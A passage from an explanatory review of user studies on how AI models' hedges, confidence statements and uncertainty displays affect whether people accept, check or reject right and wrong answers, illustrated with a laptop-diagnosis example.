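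Now suppose the assistant says "probably" for half of the wrong diagnoses and half of the right ones. An answer then has a 20% chance of being wrong whether or not it contains a hedge. A user who rejects every hedged answer avoids 10 mistakes and loses 40 correct diagnoses.

Few people treat hedges so strictly. If a user accepts 90% of bare assertions and 50% of hedged answers, the results are:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
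|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Well-aimed hedges | 12 of 20 (60%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| Hedges on half of each group | 14 of 20 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |

Even the poorly targeted hedges reduce over-reliance, but they also raise the share of right answers that users reject from 10% to 30%. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers that users accepted would miss this increase and judge the hedges a success.

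Real hedges can be closer to the badly aimed kind. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. At those rates, the laptop assistant would hedge about 5 of its wrong diagnoses and 9 of its right ones. About 36% of its hedged answers would then be wrong, compared with 17% of its unhedged ones. These hedges carry some information, but a user who rejected every hedged answer would lose more right diagnoses than wrong ones.

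The same models rarely warned users when a question left out a detail needed to answer it, such as which laptop the user meant by "it" in "Does the recall cover it?" When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. Only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing detail or what the model had assumed.

### Well-aimed hedges in a puzzle task

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley compared well-aimed and badly aimed hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle in which a person could see a target pattern and an AI, GPT-4.1, could see 24 pieces to build it from. The person described a piece, and the AI placed one and reported back, but the person couldn't see which piece it had placed. A description such as "the pink spiral" might fit two pieces, and the AI often just repeated the person's description.

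The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the UK. For each placement, participants judged how likely it was to be right, how confident the AI sounded and what they would do next, such as accept it or ask for an explanation. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages:

| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
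|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description, and hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong placements as readily as right ones. Adding well-aimed hedges and a description of what the AI had placed cut the acceptance of wrong placements by 42 points, and each accounted for about half of that. The description let people catch mistakes themselves. For example, someone who had asked for a pink spiral and read that the AI had placed a blue one could tell that something was wrong, even if the AI sounded confident.

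An assistant helping with a laptop problem can do something similar by stating what it has understood, as in "It's probably the battery, because you said the laptop only shuts down when unplugged." A user who had said the opposite could then correct it.

No real assistant could copy the well-aimed hedges, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge. They hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. People also accepted fewer of the wrong placements that weren't hedged, 37% compared with 51% when there were no hedges at all. Perhaps seeing a few hedges led them to read all the descriptions more carefully.

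For a version that a real assistant could use, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one. They added a hedge when the model spread its probability widely enough across the pieces. Of the 42 hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. On this set of placements, the model's uncertainty separated right from wrong no better than chance.

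The needless hedges lowered acceptance of those 13 right placements from 87%, when people saw only the description, to 49%, when they also saw a hedge. Hedges on wrong placements lowered acceptance by less, from 57% to 41%, and that drop was not statistically significant. The larger drop comes from very few placements, and the researchers didn't test its significance. They conclude that hedges of this kind can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is suggestive, but these hedges were clearly less useful than the well-aimed ones.

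Other tests in the study help explain the poor aim. The models became more uncertain when instructions were vaguer, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often put most of their confidence in one look-alike instead of dividing it among the candidates. Similarly, if a bad battery and a bad charger would produce the same symptoms, an assistant could write "It's the battery" without a hedge.

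The models could also have asked for clarification. In tests on the same puzzles, GPT-4.1 did so after only 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often when the original AI went on to choose the wrong piece. Nearly all the questions named the piece that might cause confusion.

Because the participants were judging recordings, their choices had no effect on what happened next. In a live puzzle, a person who asked the AI to explain might have caught the error, or might have accepted it after a reassuring answer. The AI was also right so rarely that participants were usually right to doubt it. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, needless hedges could make users doubt many more right answers.

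### Why randomly placed hedges can raise accuracy

In an earlier experiment, hedges improved people's answers even though the hedges didn't indicate which of the AI's answers were wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models’ Uncertainty Expression*, asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, with links, and the researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of these answers were right.

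One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal in the other ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
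| Right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported doing their own search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

The first-person hedges raised accuracy by a statistically significant nine points, while the four-point gain from the impersonal ones was not significant. Later papers have disagreed about this result. Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that hedging did not improve accuracy, despite the significant gain from first-person hedges.

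People couldn't have gained by rejecting answers at random. When an AI is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, switching to the opposite answer is as likely to introduce a mistake as to remove one. They must have rejected more wrong answers than right ones, and a little algebra gives a rough idea of how many. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then

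agreement = (*r* + *w*)/2

accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *w*)/2

Solving the equations gives *r* = 95% and *w* = 67% without hedges, and *r* = 98% and *w* = 52% with first-person hedges. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from statistical models. But they fit the exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, who attribute the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers.

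Since the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, people must have identified the wrong ones by other means, such as reading the links, searching or thinking harder. People in the first-person group reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Yet they were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made people more careful about everything the AI told them.

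That general wariness helped because the AI was so unreliable. People without the AI, nearly all of whom did their own searches, got 74.2% right. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, replacing its answers with results from searches like these would make users less accurate.

The first-person hedges also made people less willing to rely on the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), while the impersonal ones did not (3.36). One participant complained that the AI was too non-committal to trust. Microsoft's design guidance gives first-person hedges as an example, but warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with users.

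### Showing which part of an answer is doubtful

A single hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty in answers from GPT-4o mini. A bar showed a single figure for the whole answer. A diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third display shaded individual words in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

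The experiment followed the design of Kim and colleagues, with eight medical questions and an AI that was right on half of them. The 192 participants, nearly all of them graduates, could open links or search the web before answering.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
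| Steps in the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words, the most detailed display, raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the parts that weren't shaded. It was also a poor guide to errors because it was based on token probabilities, which partly reflect uncertainty about wording.

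Seeing the diagram made people check less. They opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They may have studied the diagram instead of checking, but their accuracy hardly changed. Checking didn't always help. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident in them, but got only half right.

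These results may differ from those of Kim and colleagues partly because these participants were already careful. Without any display, they reported doing their own search for about half of the questions, compared with 19% in the earlier study, so a warning had less room to help. The displays may also have marked uncertainty in the wrong places, because the researchers deliberately used the model's uncertainty estimates without correcting them. Each of the three displays used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing more detail.

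A display can also show users what to check first. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to check long AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate. Participants could check only five items in each text. One version of the display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed the most doubtful passages in order, explained what was doubtful about each and suggested how to check it.

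People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without errors when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Both versions used the same method to estimate how well supported a passage was, but U-Lens also listed contradictions between passages. The ranking and explanations therefore probably helped people make better use of similar information, though the experiment can't separate their effects.

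Participants were right about whether the passages they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% of the time with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small group. If an assistant flags a doubtful sentence about a recall, the user may not have to reread the whole answer, but they still have to find out whether the recall exists.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

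People differ in how often they check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time, while a browser extension recorded which other sites they visited. Eighty-two people consulted a source other than an AI for every question, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 never did.

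What the chatbot got wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. People were more likely to reject an answer if they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, so they rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones.

This experiment varied how friendly the chatbot was and didn't test hedges, but it suggests whose checking a hedge could improve. People who already check every answer don't need a hedge to remind them. A hedge could most easily help the 54 who checked selectively, by pointing them to the answers most worth checking. It's unclear whether the 63 who never checked would have reacted to "I'm not sure". In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, that phrase raised how often people opened a cited source from 30% to 70%, but the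 pilot had only six participants.

Checking doesn't always lead to better answers. Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, but people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. The second finding might not hold for questions on which several AI systems make the same mistake.

Even when an assistant hedges mainly on its wrong answers, the hedges are of limited use to someone with no better source. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. The people's decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the laptop example, a user who rejects the 15 hedged mistakes avoids buying 15 unnecessary parts, but the laptops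 will keep shutting down until somebody finds the real faults.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Users who learn whether an assistant's past answers were right can judge it by its record. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested how much stated confidence matters before and after people learn whether an answer was right. They showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most versions also indicated high or low confidence, through a label, a percentage or the wording, regardless of whether the answer was right.

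At first, people rated answers with high confidence as slightly more accurate than those with low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was almost the same size. So a meaningless confidence signal influenced ratings about as much as the answer's content did, though neither had much effect.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Which kind of signal people had seen, or whether they had seen one at all, no longer made a detectable difference.

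Confident errors seemed to do extra damage to trust, which fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. The effect of confidence also depended on whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it make a mistake. Part of the larger fall may just reflect that high confidence had made people more favorable to begin with. One person they interviewed in a separate study expected that a confident error would make them very angry and that they would probably stop using AI.

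Learning one result is very different from using an assistant for months. An experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), which Poelitz and colleagues summarize, comes closer to months of use. A model's stated confidence affected whether people thought its answers were correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

Users who do learn from experience may still misunderstand the assistant's stated confidence. Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees variously took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right, that 85% of the answer was right, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. Some changed their interpretation during the interview. One person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked, so they wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% would give that person a reason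 to skip checking, although 15% of such answers would be wrong.

Users also need to find out which answers were wrong. If an assistant suggests replacing a laptop's battery to stop it shutting down, the user will soon know whether that worked. But a user who asks about the dose of a drug may never learn that the answer was wrong, and so has little besides the assistant's wording to judge it by.
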